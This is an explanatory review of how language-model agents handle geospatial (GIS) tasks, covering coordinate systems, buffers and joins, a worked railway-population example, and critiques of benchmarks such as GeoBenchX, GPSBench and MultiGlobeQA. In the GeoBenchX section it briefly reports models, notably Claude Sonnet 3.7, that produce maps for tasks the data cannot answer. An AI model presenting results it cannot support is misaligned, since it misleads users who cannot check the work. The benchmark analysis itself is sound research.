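# Which geospatial tasks language models can solve, and where their spatial reasoning fails

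## The data, tools and steps behind a geospatial question

Geospatial analysis answers questions about places using data that records where things are. Analysts do most of it in a geographic information system (GIS), software for storing, analysing and mapping this data, such as the free desktop program QGIS. Many write short Python scripts instead. The results inform ordinary decisions. For example, *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Federal Emergency Management Agency analyses terrain, waterways and land parcels to draw the flood zones used in the national flood insurance programme.

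Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to GIS tools so that people without GIS training can type a question and get a number or a map. Whether the answer is right depends on a few ideas that GIS professionals learn early and then mostly stop noticing.

### Shapes, grids and coordinates

Vector data represents places as points, lines or polygons. A seaport is a point, a railway is a line, a country is a polygon, and each shape comes with a row of facts, such as a name and a country code. QGIS's *Raster Data* defines a raster as a grid of cells that each hold one value for the ground they cover. In a population raster, each value is an estimate of how many people live in that cell. A lot of useful information has no geometry. For example, a World Bank table of GDP by country and year has to be attached to shapes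 before it can become a map.

A coordinate reference system (CRS) defines how coordinates correspond to positions on Earth and what units they use. A geographic CRS gives positions in degrees of latitude and longitude. The most common is WGS 84, which GPS and many public datasets use. A projected CRS flattens part of the globe onto a plane and usually measures in metres. Flattening always distorts at least one of area, distance and angle, so cartographers limit the distortion by projecting small regions separately. The Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM) system, for instance, divides the world into 60 zones, each 6 degrees of longitude wide.

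Coordinates in degrees can cause errors in distance calculations because degrees are not lengths. One degree of latitude spans 60 nautical miles (about 111 km) everywhere, according to QGIS's *Coordinate Reference Systems*. One degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator, less than 70 km at London and zero at the poles. GeoPandas, a Python library that many GIS agents rely on for vector data, treats all coordinates as points on a flat plane and returns distances in whatever units the coordinates use. *Reprojecting geographic data*, a chapter of geocompx's textbook on geographic data in Python, gives an example with two points that both represent London, one in degrees and the other in metres on the British national grid. The calculated distance between them is 559,715, which is not a distance in any unit because the two sets of coordinates use different units.

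### Joins, buffers and maps

GeoPandas' *Merging data* describes the two kinds of join that analysts use to combine datasets. An attribute join links two tables by a shared name or code. For example, the GDP table and the country polygons both have a country code, so each polygon can be matched with its GDP. A spatial join links two layers by position, so they don't need a shared code. One of Pothuri and colleagues' tasks uses a spatial join to tag every address point in New York City with the borough that contains it.

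Other operations make new shapes. A buffer is the zone within a set distance of a feature, and it is always a polygon, even around a point or a line. A centroid is the centre point of a polygon. It is useful for measuring rough distances between districts, but it loses the polygon's shape, and the centroid of a crescent-shaped lake can fall on dry land. An overlay combines two polygon layers. Intersection keeps the area they share, union keeps the area of both, and difference keeps the part of the first layer outside the second.

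Zonal statistics combine vector and raster data by summarising the raster cells that fall under a polygon. The *User Manual* for rasterstats, a Python package for zonal statistics, gives the mean rainfall and highest elevation of an administrative unit as examples. GIScience's *Basic Raster Operations* lists about a dozen ways to summarise the cells, including a sum, which turns a population raster into a count of the people in each polygon.

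Many of the maps people ask for are choropleths, which shade each area by one statistic. A bivariate map uses a two-way colour scheme to show two statistics for each area, so a reader can pick out, say, countries with high incomes and low electricity use.

### One question, step by step

*GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them, for language models with GIS tools. One of its tasks is "How many people live within 1 km from a railway in Bangladesh?" A trained analyst would answer this in about six steps.

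1. Load three layers: railways (lines), country boundaries (polygons) and population (a raster).
2. Select the railways in Bangladesh. If the railway layer has a country column, this is a simple filter. If it does not, the analyst has to keep the lines that cross the Bangladesh polygon, and then decide what to do with a line that continues into India. Cutting it at the border is sensible, since otherwise the count will include people in India.
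3. Convert the railways to a CRS in metres. Bangladesh straddles the line between UTM zones 45 and 46, so no single zone fits it exactly. For a question like this the choice hardly matters, because using either zone for the whole country stretches distances by well under 1%.
4. Buffer the lines by 1,000 metres, which gives strips 2 km wide.
5. Merge the strips where they overlap, so that they form one shape.
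6. Convert that shape to the CRS of the population raster and sum the cells inside it. Cells with no data often hold a placeholder such as −9999, which has to stay out of the sum. If the cells are a kilometre across, the strip is only two or three cells wide, and the rule for cells that its edge cuts through can shift the total noticeably.

An agent goes through the same steps in a loop. A program sends the model the question and a list of functions, with each one's name, description and arguments. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run one function with stated arguments, and the program runs the function and sends back the result. The model reads the result and writes its next call, and so on until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. Krechetova and Kochedykov supplied 23 functions and allowed 25 rounds. With fewer rounds, some complex tasks could not finish, and more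 rounds did not raise success rates. Some agents write and run their own code instead of calling ready-made functions, but the loop is the same.

The model often sees only a summary of the data it is working with. In Krechetova and Kochedykov's setup, a function that produces a layer saves it under a name in a shared store and returns to the model the number of rows, the columns, their data types and the number of cells with values. An analyst looking at the map would notice if a buffer covered half of South Asia, but a model reading "one row, one geometry column" would not.

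Suppose the agent skips step 3 and asks for a buffer of 1, meaning one kilometre. Most GIS software reads a buffer distance in the layer's map units, as QGIS's *Vector Spatial Analysis (Buffers)* explains, and here those units are degrees. The buffer then extends about 100 km from every railway, covering nearly all of Bangladesh and a wide belt of India, and the sum is roughly the population of all of Bangladesh. GeoPandas warns that the results "are likely incorrect" but still returns a shape, and the warning reaches the model only if the tool's author chose to pass it along.

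The warning can also fail to appear. GeoPandas has one function that recalculates coordinates in a new CRS and another that only changes the label on the existing ones. If an agent uses the second on a layer in degrees, the layer can end up labelled as being in metres while its coordinates are still in degrees, and GeoPandas no longer gives the warning. Tool design can remove part of this problem. The buffer function in GeoBenchX takes its distance in metres, so the model doesn't have to handle map units at that step.

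The second silent error comes from skipping step 5. Buffering a whole table produces a separate buffer for each row, as the census-tract example in Python GIS Book's *Geometric data manipulations* shows, and the analyst has to combine them to get a single zone. In an invented example where Bangladesh has only two railway lines, 300,000 people live within 1 km of the first and 200,000 within 1 km of the second, with 50,000 people included in both counts. Adding the two counts gives 500,000, but the correct total is 450,000. A real railway layer may break each line into many segments, and the buffers of neighbouring segments overlap where they meet, so the double counting happens all along the network.

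This second error is probably the more dangerous of the two. Someone who knows that Bangladesh has around 170 million people will be suspicious of an answer near 170 million, but nobody will be suspicious of 500,000. More generally, Pothuri and colleagues point out that a GIS workflow can run to the end without an error and still be spatially wrong, because each step uses whatever the previous one produced.

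### The same tools on an easier map

By contrast, a request to map GDP per capita by country needs an attribute join but no geometric calculation. The agent loads the table and the country polygons, links them by country code and draws a choropleth. Krechetova and Kochedykov count two tool calls for most maps like this, once the agent has picked its datasets, and three for a bivariate map. The polygons are only used to draw the map, so a poor choice of CRS can make Greenland look too big, but the colours are still correct.

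If the agent joins on names and one table has "Ivory Coast" where the other has "Côte d'Ivoire", the country is blank or missing from the map, again with no error message. The agent also has to choose a year for which most countries have data, and for a bivariate map both statistics should come from the same year. Mistakes in these steps are mistakes about tables, and a model that is good with spreadsheets could avoid them all without knowing any geography beyond country names.

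### Long chains and hard steps

The railway question is harder than the GDP map because it has a greater chain length (the number of dependent steps a task needs) and because its steps take more spatial judgement. Studies often mix these two sources of difficulty.

Tasks with more steps are more likely to fail, even when each step is easy. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruined the result, it would correctly finish a 5-step task about 77% of the time, a 12-step task 54% of the time and a 43-step task 11% of the time. The 95% is illustrative, and real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back. These task lengths are realistic. About three quarters of the solvable tasks in GeoBenchX take 4 to 6 tool calls and the longest take 14, while the tasks of Pothuri and colleagues take 11.7 on average and up to 43.

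A task of any length can fail because of poor spatial judgement. Finding how far a district is from the nearest port may take only two or three tool calls, but the agent has to measure in metres and decide whether to start from the district's edge or its centroid. Combining ten national statistics into one index and mapping it could take thirty calls but require no spatial decisions.

Whether to merge buffers also depends on the question. In another of Pothuri and colleagues' tasks, the agent draws a 400-metre buffer around each census tract in New York and calculates what percentage of each buffer is parkland. Neighbouring buffers overlap heavily, but they have to stay separate because each tract needs its own figure. An agent that always merges buffers will get the Bangladesh question right but this one wrong.

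Benchmarks tend to raise spatial and planning difficulty together. The harder task groups in GeoBenchX involve buffers and raster overlaps and also require longer plans, so a lower score on those groups could come from either. Pothuri and colleagues partly address this problem by having experts mark each task in advance with its likely spatial pitfalls. However, it may not be possible to separate the two cleanly. A missing merge in a log of tool calls looks like a planning error, but the model may have failed to recognise that the strips overlapped.

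### What different tests can see

Researchers test models on this kind of work in several ways, and the railway question helps show how they differ. The simplest way is to ask the model a question and score its reply. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) does this for eight types of task, ranging from predicting coordinates to finding a path. A test like this would mark 500,000 as wrong without showing why.

Krechetova and Kochedykov use other language models as judges to compare the agent's tool calls with a reference solution, the sequence of steps that the benchmark counts as correct. That should catch the missing merge, but the judges don't check the final number. Pothuri and colleagues check the output file against a correct one, within a small tolerance. They object to comparing steps because a workflow can resemble the right one and still give the wrong result. The objection is reasonable, but matching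 files only works where there is one right file, and they concede that it cannot score open-ended requests or the design of a map.

Some benchmarks ask the model for code, and either run the script or compare its text with a reference script. Text comparison is weak because a script that lacks only the merge looks almost identical to a correct one. Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the setup around it. For example, replacing a buffer function that takes map units with one that takes metres would show how many failures come from the tool. A few studies run agents inside working GIS software, where the files are messier and a person has to be able to use the output.

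## Spatial questions answered without tools

The simplest way to test a model's grasp of geography is to ask it questions without giving it a calculator, map or search engine. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, February 2026) tested 14 models this way on 17 kinds of question, drawn mostly from a database of the world's cities. The models were all released in 2025 and ranged from small open ones such as Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could write out their working, but the researchers switched off or turned down the long private reasoning that many of them can do before answering.

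In nine of the 17 kinds the question supplies the coordinates, so the model only has to calculate.

| What the model has to work out | Average of 14 models (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest box around several points | 97.6 | 100.0 (several) |
| Distance between two points | 90.6 | 99.9 (GPT-5.1 and two others) |
| Degrees, minutes and seconds as decimals, or the reverse | 88.3 | 90.4 (Qwen3-30B) |
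| Bearing from one point to another | 77.6 | 99.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Compass direction (north, south, east or west) | 53.6 | 70.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Which points to keep when simplifying a route | 42.2 | 96.3 (GPT-5.1) |
| Conversion to or from a projected CRS | 39.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5.1) |
| Point part of the way along a route | 16.1 | 71.4 (GPT-5.1) |
| Area of a polygon | 11.0 | 53.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

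The averages hide a wide spread. On conversions to or from a projected CRS, GPT-5.1 scored 90.8% and Qwen3-8B scored 3.8%.

The compass row is somewhat suspect, because GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on bearings but only 70.7% on this much coarser question about the same thing. One sample item asks for the direction from a point in Kenya to a point in Portugal, and the answer key gives west. The paper's own formula gives a bearing of about 321°, which is closer to north. The points are 42.7 degrees apart in longitude and 40.2 degrees apart in latitude, so the key may have been made by choosing the axis with the larger difference, though the paper describes no such rule.

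### Tokyo to Sydney by hand

Truong and colleagues' sample items include finding the bearing from Tokyo to Sydney. A bearing is the compass direction in which the shortest route starts, in degrees clockwise from north. Both the bearing and the distance can be calculated from the coordinates of Tokyo (35.6762, 139.6503) and Sydney (−33.8688, 151.2093), which are written with latitude first and a minus sign for south.

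The distance comes from the haversine formula, which treats the Earth as a sphere with a radius of 6,371 km.

1. Subtract the coordinates. Sydney is 69.5450° further south and 11.5590° further east.
2. Combine the differences: a = sin²(69.5450°/2) + cos(35.6762°) × cos(−33.8688°) × sin²(11.5590°/2) = 0.3253 + 0.0068 = 0.3321.
3. Turn this into the angle between the two cities as seen from the centre of the Earth: 2 × arcsin(√0.3321) = 70.38°, or 1.2284 radians.
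4. Multiply by the radius: 1.2284 × 6,371 = 7,826 km.

The bearing needs three more steps.

5. y = sin(11.5590°) × cos(−33.8688°) = 0.1664.
6. x = cos(35.6762°) × sin(−33.8688°) − sin(35.6762°) × cos(−33.8688°) × cos(11.5590°) = −0.4527 − 0.4744 = −0.9271.
7. Find the angle whose tangent is y/x. Two angles fit, and the signs of x and y pick out the right one, 169.83°. That is slightly east of due south, and it matches the answer key.

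This calculation takes a minute with a calculator, but a model without one has to recall or approximate eleven sines, cosines, roots and inverse functions and get every sign right. Each row below changes one thing in the calculation.

| Slip | Distance | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,826 km | 169.8° |
| Rounding √a to 0.58 | 7,884 km | 169.8° |
| Dropping the minus sign on Sydney's latitude | 1,074 km | 97.4° |
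| Subtracting the longitudes in the wrong order | 7,826 km | 190.2° |
| Ignoring the signs of x and y in step 7 | 7,826 km | 349.8° |

Rounding barely matters here, and the pass mark for distance is generous. Truong and colleagues allow an error of 5%, or 391 km on this route. For a point part of the way along a route, they allow only 0.01°, or about 1 km. GPT-4.1 failed on a route of some 4,200 km between a Chicago neighbourhood and a town in Venezuela because it put the midpoint about 8 km from the right place. The strict pass mark therefore contributes a lot to the low scores on that task.

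Other errors were large. For a four-sided area in Australia, GPT-4.1 named the right formula but did not carry out the calculation, and answered 2.2 million km² instead of 371,518 km². When converting a point in Kenya to UTM, it dropped a digit from the northing, which puts the point in Antarctica.

A program avoids all of this with one call to pyproj, the Python library that GeoPandas uses for coordinate work. The function takes both coordinate pairs and returns the bearing and distance. It treats the Earth as slightly flattened, so its distance for this route is about 0.4% shorter than the one above. The language model still has to put longitude before latitude in the call and interpret the distance as metres.

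### What models know about places

Truong and colleagues' other eight kinds of question need knowledge of the world as well as calculation. Models did well where coarse knowledge was enough. They averaged 99.5% at picking which of four cities with the same name lies at given coordinates, because the four are usually in different countries. When asked only which city lies at the coordinates, the models got the country right in 59% to 97% of cases, the province in 26% to 73% and the city itself in 1% to 23%. They often named a larger place nearby. For Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a different town in the same province.

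Truong and colleagues also shifted the coordinates by up to a kilometre and found that accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the models understand coordinates and have not just memorised them, but the experiment is too weak to support this. A kilometre rarely moves a point into another country, and city-level accuracy was about 7% before the shift, so it could not fall much.

Regional gaps are better evidence about where the models' knowledge comes from. Models named the right city for 14.7% of coordinates in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. Distance scores, which depend on arithmetic alone, ranged only from 74.6% to 83.3% across regions.

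General knowledge can mislead models on direction questions that give only city names, where they averaged 51.8%. Truong and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 22 direction questions that Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf published in 2024 to expose this kind of mistake. One asks whether Toronto is north-east or north-west of Portland, Oregon. Toronto is further south, at 43.7° against 45.5°, but a model that reasons from "Canada is north of the United States" will place it further north. GPT-4.1 got 9 of the 22 right with names alone and 14 with coordinates in the prompt. Eight stayed wrong both times, so missing coordinates were not the whole problem, though 22 questions is a very small set.

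### Supplying the facts

Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) separated missing facts from failed calculation more directly in *MultiGlobeQA*, a benchmark of 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories. Typical questions are "How far is Mbélé from Bilsem?", "Does Basey completely surround Maragat?" and "Which pharmacies are within 5 km of KFC?" They calculated every answer by querying a geographic database, then tested eight open-weight models and Gemini 3 Flash on about 5,000 of the questions in English.

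Answering from memory, the nine models got between 12.4% and 22.7% of the questions right. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 28.8%. Most of the correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, and only one model did better on those than answering "no" every time. On the other questions, no model scored above 11.6%. Asking the models to reason first lowered the scores of seven of the nine, partly because some reached the length limit before giving an answer.

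These scores are a poor measure of spatial ability, since many of the places are small shops and villages whose locations no model could be expected to know. Models also differed in how often they answered at all. Gemma 3 answered 96.5% of the questions and got 17.3% of those right, while gpt-oss-120B answered only 24.1% and got about half of those right.

Böckling and colleagues then put the facts needed for each answer, such as the coordinates of both places, into the prompt. Scores rose to between 29.6% and 57.0%. When the models could also write and run Python code, the best score was 65.3%, from Qwen3.8-27B. Extra reasoning raised the best score to 67.8%.

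With facts and code, the nine models averaged 86% on coordinate questions and 85% on directions, but 26% on the shape of areas and 24% on what lies within a given distance. More than half of the questions in that last group ask how many people live within some radius of a place, like the Bangladesh railway question but with distance measured from a point instead of a line. The models almost never answered these population questions correctly.

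The models also had trouble with grid codes, which name a cell on the Earth's surface with a short string. A geohash, the simplest kind, is made by halving the ranges of longitude and latitude in turn and recording which half the point falls in, so a model can produce one with a short loop. The models got 63.3% of these right. Accuracy fell to 19.9% for H3 and S2 codes, which require projecting the globe onto the faces of a solid and then numbering the cells within each face.

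The remaining failures in Böckling and colleagues' tests have several causes, so their conclusion that calculation is the bottleneck is probably too simple. Some models ran out of space for the supplied facts. On the questions where no model hit a technical error, the best score was 75.2%. Some questions also omit information needed to answer them. For example, the answer key gives a yes or no for "Is La ceiba far from Tienda?", but the question doesn't define how far is "far".

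The models in the main test also score well below the leading models. Böckling and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a sample of 109 questions, with the facts supplied and its own coding setup, and it got 73.4% right. Qwen3.8-27B got 52.9% on the same sample, or 64.2% with extra reasoning. Fable 5.1 correctly answered every question that at least four of the nine other models had solved, and 7 of the 28 that none of them had. It would probably score higher on the full benchmark, which is easier than the sample.

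Böckling and colleagues grouped countries by World Bank income level and adjusted for differences in the mix of questions. When answering from memory, eight of the nine models did better on high-income countries than on low-income ones, by up to 5.8 points. With facts and code supplied, the gap widened for all eight open-weight models, and all nine models did worse on low-income countries, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. Supplying the facts should have closed the gap if the only cause were that models have read less about poorer countries. The supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, so richer map data may explain part of the gap. Accuracy did not rise steadily with income, since most models did best on middle-income countries.

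### Relations, headings and coordinate programs

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) tests which parts of spatial reasoning fail, using three kinds of puzzle that involve no geography. Each puzzle has four possible answers.

- **Relations.** D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B and E is right of D. Where is E relative to A? The step left and the step right cancel out, so E is directly behind A.
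- **Headings.** You face north, then turn right, left, around and right. You end up facing west.
- **Coordinate programs.** You start at (0, 0, 0), move forward 3 and right 2, reflect the position, and move up 1. Where are you?

The models tested were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2024, and they could reply only with a single letter and no working. The results are too old to show what current models can do (Qwen3.8, for example, came out in August 2026), but they still help show where the difficulty lies.

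On the English puzzles, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 got 49% of relations, 28% of headings and 62% of coordinate programs right. Guessing would score 25%, so there is no sign that it tracked headings, and its wrong answers leaned towards common directions such as north and east. As the chain grew, accuracy on relations dropped sharply at middling lengths and then partly recovered, which An and colleagues suspect came from cruder shortcuts. When the model made a mistake, it often got one axis right, such as left and right, and the other wrong.

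Coordinate programs gave the best results, and many of their failures were arithmetic mistakes. Once An and colleagues set those aside, accuracy was similar to that on relations. Their sample item is also flawed. Reflecting a point across the z-axis should flip the signs of both x and y, giving (−2, −3, 1), which is not among the four options. The options only work if the instruction means flipping the sign of z.

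Llama-3-8B scored between 0% and 4% on every task, far below chance. This looks like a failure to answer in the required format, because An and colleagues' results from inside the network were about as good as those for Qwen.

The study also recorded the models' activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a question. It then fitted linear probes, which use a weighted sum of one layer's activations to predict a spatial fact, such as the true final position. A probe's score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. For Qwen2.5, the best layers reached 0.37 for relative position and 0.40 for coordinates, although the paper's text gives about 0.25 for coordinates. Headings scored about zero at every layer. The scores peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end of the network, where the model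 forms its answer.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so An and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They took the middle-layer activations from a coordinate program with one move reversed and pasted them into the original run. The model's answer shifted towards the altered program's, so the model does use that information. They also deleted the activation components that seemed most related to space. This cut accuracy by 14.5% on coordinate programs and by 29% on headings, but the second figure is hard to interpret because the model was close to guessing before the deletion.

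### Geometry as an input

Text may be a poor way to give shapes to a model, so Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues tried an alternative in *From Symbolic to Geometric* (June 2026). In their Spatial Language Model, a separate encoder turns each point, line or polygon into a list of a few hundred numbers that captures its shape and position. The model, a modified Qwen3-8B, receives that list in the prompt as if it were a single word. Chu and colleagues trained it on 30,000 questions whose answers list the distances or areas needed, so that it works out each one before comparing them.

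They also built a benchmark, SpatialEval, from maps of Beijing, Los Angeles and US states and counties. A 2024 benchmark of vision and language models has the same name. The rival models received the coordinates as text. Errors are averages in map units, apparently metres and square metres.

| Task | Spatial Language Model | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a point to a line, Beijing (error) | 785 | 23,024 | 2,600 |
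| Distance from a point to a line, Los Angeles (error) | 883 | 4,697 | 1,688 |
| Which is nearest, points and lines, Beijing (% right) | 80.5 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| How two US areas relate, such as touching or containing (% right) | 87.2 | 49.2 | 33.6 |
| Length of a line, Los Angeles (error) | 204 | 279 | 156 |
| Area of a polygon, Beijing (error) | 1,376 | 1,315 | 1,217 |

The new model is clearly better when a question involves two or more shapes, but its results on single shapes are mixed. On polygon areas, it did somewhat worse than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Beijing, better in Los Angeles (an error of 1,175, against 1,292 and 1,562), and much better on US states and counties. The comparison favors the new model, though, because Chu and colleagues told the other models to output only a number. This kept them from writing out intermediate steps like those in the Tokyo to Sydney calculation,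 and finding the distance from a point to a winding road takes far more steps.

The accuracy results for the Spatial Language Model exclude agents because the aim was to measure what a model can do by itself. The Spatial Language Model took about 2 seconds per distance question, compared with 22 for an agent with a distance function and 140 for plain Qwen3-8B with written reasoning. It is faster, but a GIS function returns the exact distance between two shapes, and an average error of 785 metres is too large for counting the people within 1 km of a railway.

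### From a map to words and back

Agents also work with maps as images, and an agent that could read its own map might catch errors that a tool's text summary omits. *LMM Modality Transfer* (Majic, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) tested a basic form of this skill on 900 generated grids of coloured squares, similar to tiny land-cover maps. The grids ranged from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 cells and had three to five colours. GPT-5 described each grid in words, and OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1 redrew it from the description alone. If both models performed perfectly, the redrawn grid would match the original.

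With three colours, the errors stayed low for grids up to 6 by 6 and jumped at 7 by 7. With five colours, they were common at almost every size. Some redrawn grids had missing rows, merged cells or colours that weren't in the original.

It is unclear how much of this is a failure to see or describe space, because the prompt asked only for a text that other models could use for spatial reasoning. From 7 by 7 upwards, GPT-5 sometimes described the pattern in general terms, or listed a few rows and offered to supply the rest on request. Those replies were reasonable given the vague prompt, but they gave the image generator too little to work from. Majic and colleagues accept that a clearer prompt would probably help, and they did not test the generator alone by giving it a correct description. Both models were also from 2025. An agent that works with rasters can mostly avoid the problem by using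 code to read every cell exactly, so it matters more when an agent has to check a finished map visually.

### Missing representation or missing arithmetic

These results may mean that language models lack a proper internal representation of space and rely on patterns in text. The best evidence for this is a control in Chu and colleagues' experiment, which trained the same Qwen3-8B on the same questions but gave it coordinates as text instead of the encoder's numbers. Its average error on distances from points to lines in Beijing was 6,392, against 785 for the version with the encoder, and more training did not help. However, the encoder had already been trained to summarise shapes, so it does some of the spatial processing for the model. The experiment shows that long strings of digits are a bad format for a small model, but not that large models have no sense of space.

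The other reading is that models mostly know what to do but make mistakes in calculations or facts. GPT-4.1 named the right area formula before giving a wildly wrong answer, and coordinates corrected its mistake about Toronto. In Böckling and colleagues' tests, adding code to the supplied facts raised the scores of seven of the eight open-weight models by 7 to 26 points. Training also helps with some calculations. Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on their own questions, which raised its score on polygon areas from 0% to 25.9%, although its score on bearings fell from 90.5% to 78.2%.

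The second reading fits the evidence better for questions about coordinates. It is still unclear which reading is right for headings and chains of relations, because An and colleagues used small, old models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and none of the other four studies examined a newer model's activations.

These scores are a poor guide to how an agent with tools will do. GPT-5-mini scored 99.9% on distances and 0% on polygon areas, but an agent built on it would use a function for both. The agent would still have to choose the data, the CRS, the function and its arguments, and a question that supplies the coordinates tests almost none of those choices. In Böckling and colleagues' runs with code, models called a function that does not exist in the H3 library on 61% of the grid-code questions, usually one from an earlier version. The share was 96% for gpt-oss-120B,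 a 2025 model, and 5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

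## Tests that compare an agent's steps with a reference solution

A model with tools can use them to calculate a sine or look up a small town's location, but it still has to choose suitable data and call suitable functions in a sensible order. One way to test this is to write down a correct sequence of calls for each task and compare the agent's calls with it. GeoBenchX, the source of the Bangladesh railway question, uses language models to make this comparison. GeoNatureAgent, a 2026 benchmark of environmental questions about Spain and Portugal, uses fixed rules.

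### What GeoBenchX asks for

Krechetova and Kochedykov wrote 202 tasks, most of them a single casual sentence. In the first version, from early 2025, they sorted almost all of the tasks into four groups.

- Merge and map (36 tasks): attach a table of statistics to shapes and colour the map.
- Process, merge and map (56 tasks): do the same after some filtering or calculation, such as dividing one column by another.
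- Spatial operations (53 tasks): use buffers, spatial joins, line lengths or sums of raster cells.
- Heatmaps and contour lines (54 tasks): a heatmap shades the places where points cluster most densely, and contour lines join places with the same value, such as the same elevation.

Many of the tasks can't be solved with the data and tools supplied, and one of the 23 functions exists only to refuse them. Refusal matters because people who can't use a GIS usually can't tell whether the data needed to answer their question exists.

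The agent's instructions describe it as a geographer who "answers the questions with maps whenever possible", forbid it to ask the user anything, and tell it to infer reasonable values when information is missing. But they also tell it to refuse if the data covers only part of the requested area. An agent that tries too hard to produce a map is therefore partly following its instructions.

### Mapping GDP and electricity use together

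Suppose a user asks for one map of GDP and electricity use in Africa. With GeoBenchX's functions, an agent would go through these steps.

1. Choose the datasets. If the catalogue has both totals and figures per person, the agent should normally take the figures per person. Total GDP and total electricity use both rise with population, so a map of totals would mostly show which countries are large.
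2. Check how each table identifies countries. A shared country code is safest. If there are only names, the agent should list the names in each table before matching them, because the World Bank writes "Egypt, Arab Rep." where a map layer probably has "Egypt".
3. Choose a year.
4. Merge the first table with the country polygons, then merge the second table with the result. If a table has one row per country per year and the agent has not filtered it to one year, each country matches dozens of rows. The merged layer then has dozens of copies of each polygon stacked on top of each other, and the map shows whichever copy the program draws last.
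5. Call the bivariate map function with the names of the two columns. Such maps often split each statistic into low, middle and high, which gives nine colours. A country that lacks either figure can't have one.

None of these steps involves geometry.

### Which year to map

GeoBenchX's instructions include rules for step 3. If the user gives no date, the agent should map the latest period with data for more than 70% of the places in question. For a bivariate map, it should use the same year for both statistics, even if one has newer data.

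The agent still has to decide which places count towards the 70%. World Bank tables also have rows for groups of countries, such as sub-Saharan Africa, which would distort the count. The agent also has to decide whether the 70% applies to each statistic separately or to the countries that have both. The invented figures below show why this matters. They cover 54 African countries, so the threshold is 38.

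| Year | Countries with GDP | Countries with electricity use | Countries with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 | 21 | 20 |
| 2022 | 52 | 39 | 37 |
| 2021 | 52 | 44 | 43 |

In 2022 each statistic passes the threshold on its own, but only 37 countries have both. The rules allow an agent to check each column separately, which leads it to map 2022, or to count only the countries with both statistics, which leads it to map 2021.

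There is little evidence on how often models choose the wrong period. Krechetova and Kochedykov list seven types of error without saying how common each one is, and a wrong year is not among them. This may only mean that models can follow a rule written in their prompt. Users of ordinary chatbots supply no such rule, and GeoBenchX does not test how models behave without one. Choosing the period is harder for agents that work with satellite images, because they need both a start date and an end date.

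### How the judges grade

GeoBenchX has three judges, which grade each list of tool calls as a match, a partial match or no match.

In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) re-analysed twelve benchmarks of geospatial agents, including the published second version of GeoBenchX. They report that the three judges agreed with human graders on 96%, 94% and 88% of 50 tasks. This is good agreement, but with only 50 tasks, an observed 88% is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 94%. The 50 were also calibration tasks. If the researchers adjusted the judges' instructions to agree with people on those tasks, agreement on the other 152 is probably lower.

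Judges in other benchmarks have been less reliable. In MapEval, where agents answer questions through online map services, a judge scored Claude as handling 55% of unanswerable questions correctly, but manual inspection found that it handled about 80% correctly. In OpenEarthAgent, switching to a more lenient judge raised scores by up to 15 points, though the order of the models stayed the same. Small differences between GeoBenchX scores therefore don't mean much, especially as each model attempted each task only once.

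### Scores by group, and the agent that always refuses

The first version of GeoBenchX tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each group that counted as a match. The last row gives the score an agent would get by refusing every task.

| Model | Merge and map | Process, merge and map | Spatial operations | Heatmaps and contours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
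| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 72 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 68 | 53 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 66 | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 65 | 42 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 | 33 | 33 | 12 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 46 | 39 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32 | 39 | 26 | 53 |
| Average of the seven | 56 | 47 | 34 | 30 |
| Always refusing | 17 | 50 | 43 | 76 |

The 72% in the top row may be a misprint. The three grades for that model and group add up to 104%, so the true figure could be 68%, the same as for Gemini 2.0.

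The groups contain very different shares of unsolvable tasks, so the fall in averages from left to right is not clear evidence that models do worse as tasks become more spatial. An agent that refused every task would beat every model on both spatial operations and heatmaps. Over all four groups, it would score about 49%, and only GPT-4o did better, with about 51%.

The heatmap column barely measures skill with heatmaps, because about 41 of the 54 tasks were unsolvable. The two highest scores belong to o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, the two weakest models on the easiest group, probably because they refused often. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 6%, which means that it refused at most 8% of the unsolvable heatmap tasks. It also made about six more tool calls per task than the reference solution, evidently trying to produce a result.

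Although the scores combine solvable and unsolvable tasks, they still limit what share of the solvable tasks a model could have got right. In the merge-and-map group, 83% of tasks are solvable, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 matched 66% of the whole group. Even if it correctly refused every unsolvable task, which would account for 17 points, the other 49 points came from solvable tasks, so it solved at least 59% of those. In the spatial operations group, 57% of tasks are solvable, and it matched 31% of the whole group. Even if none of those matches were refusals, it solved at most 54% of the solvable tasks. Its success rate on solvable tasks was therefore lower for spatial operations than for merging. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 gives at least 61% on merging and at most 53% on spatial operations. For the other five models the two ranges overlap, so the published scores aren't enough to tell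 whether their success rates fell.

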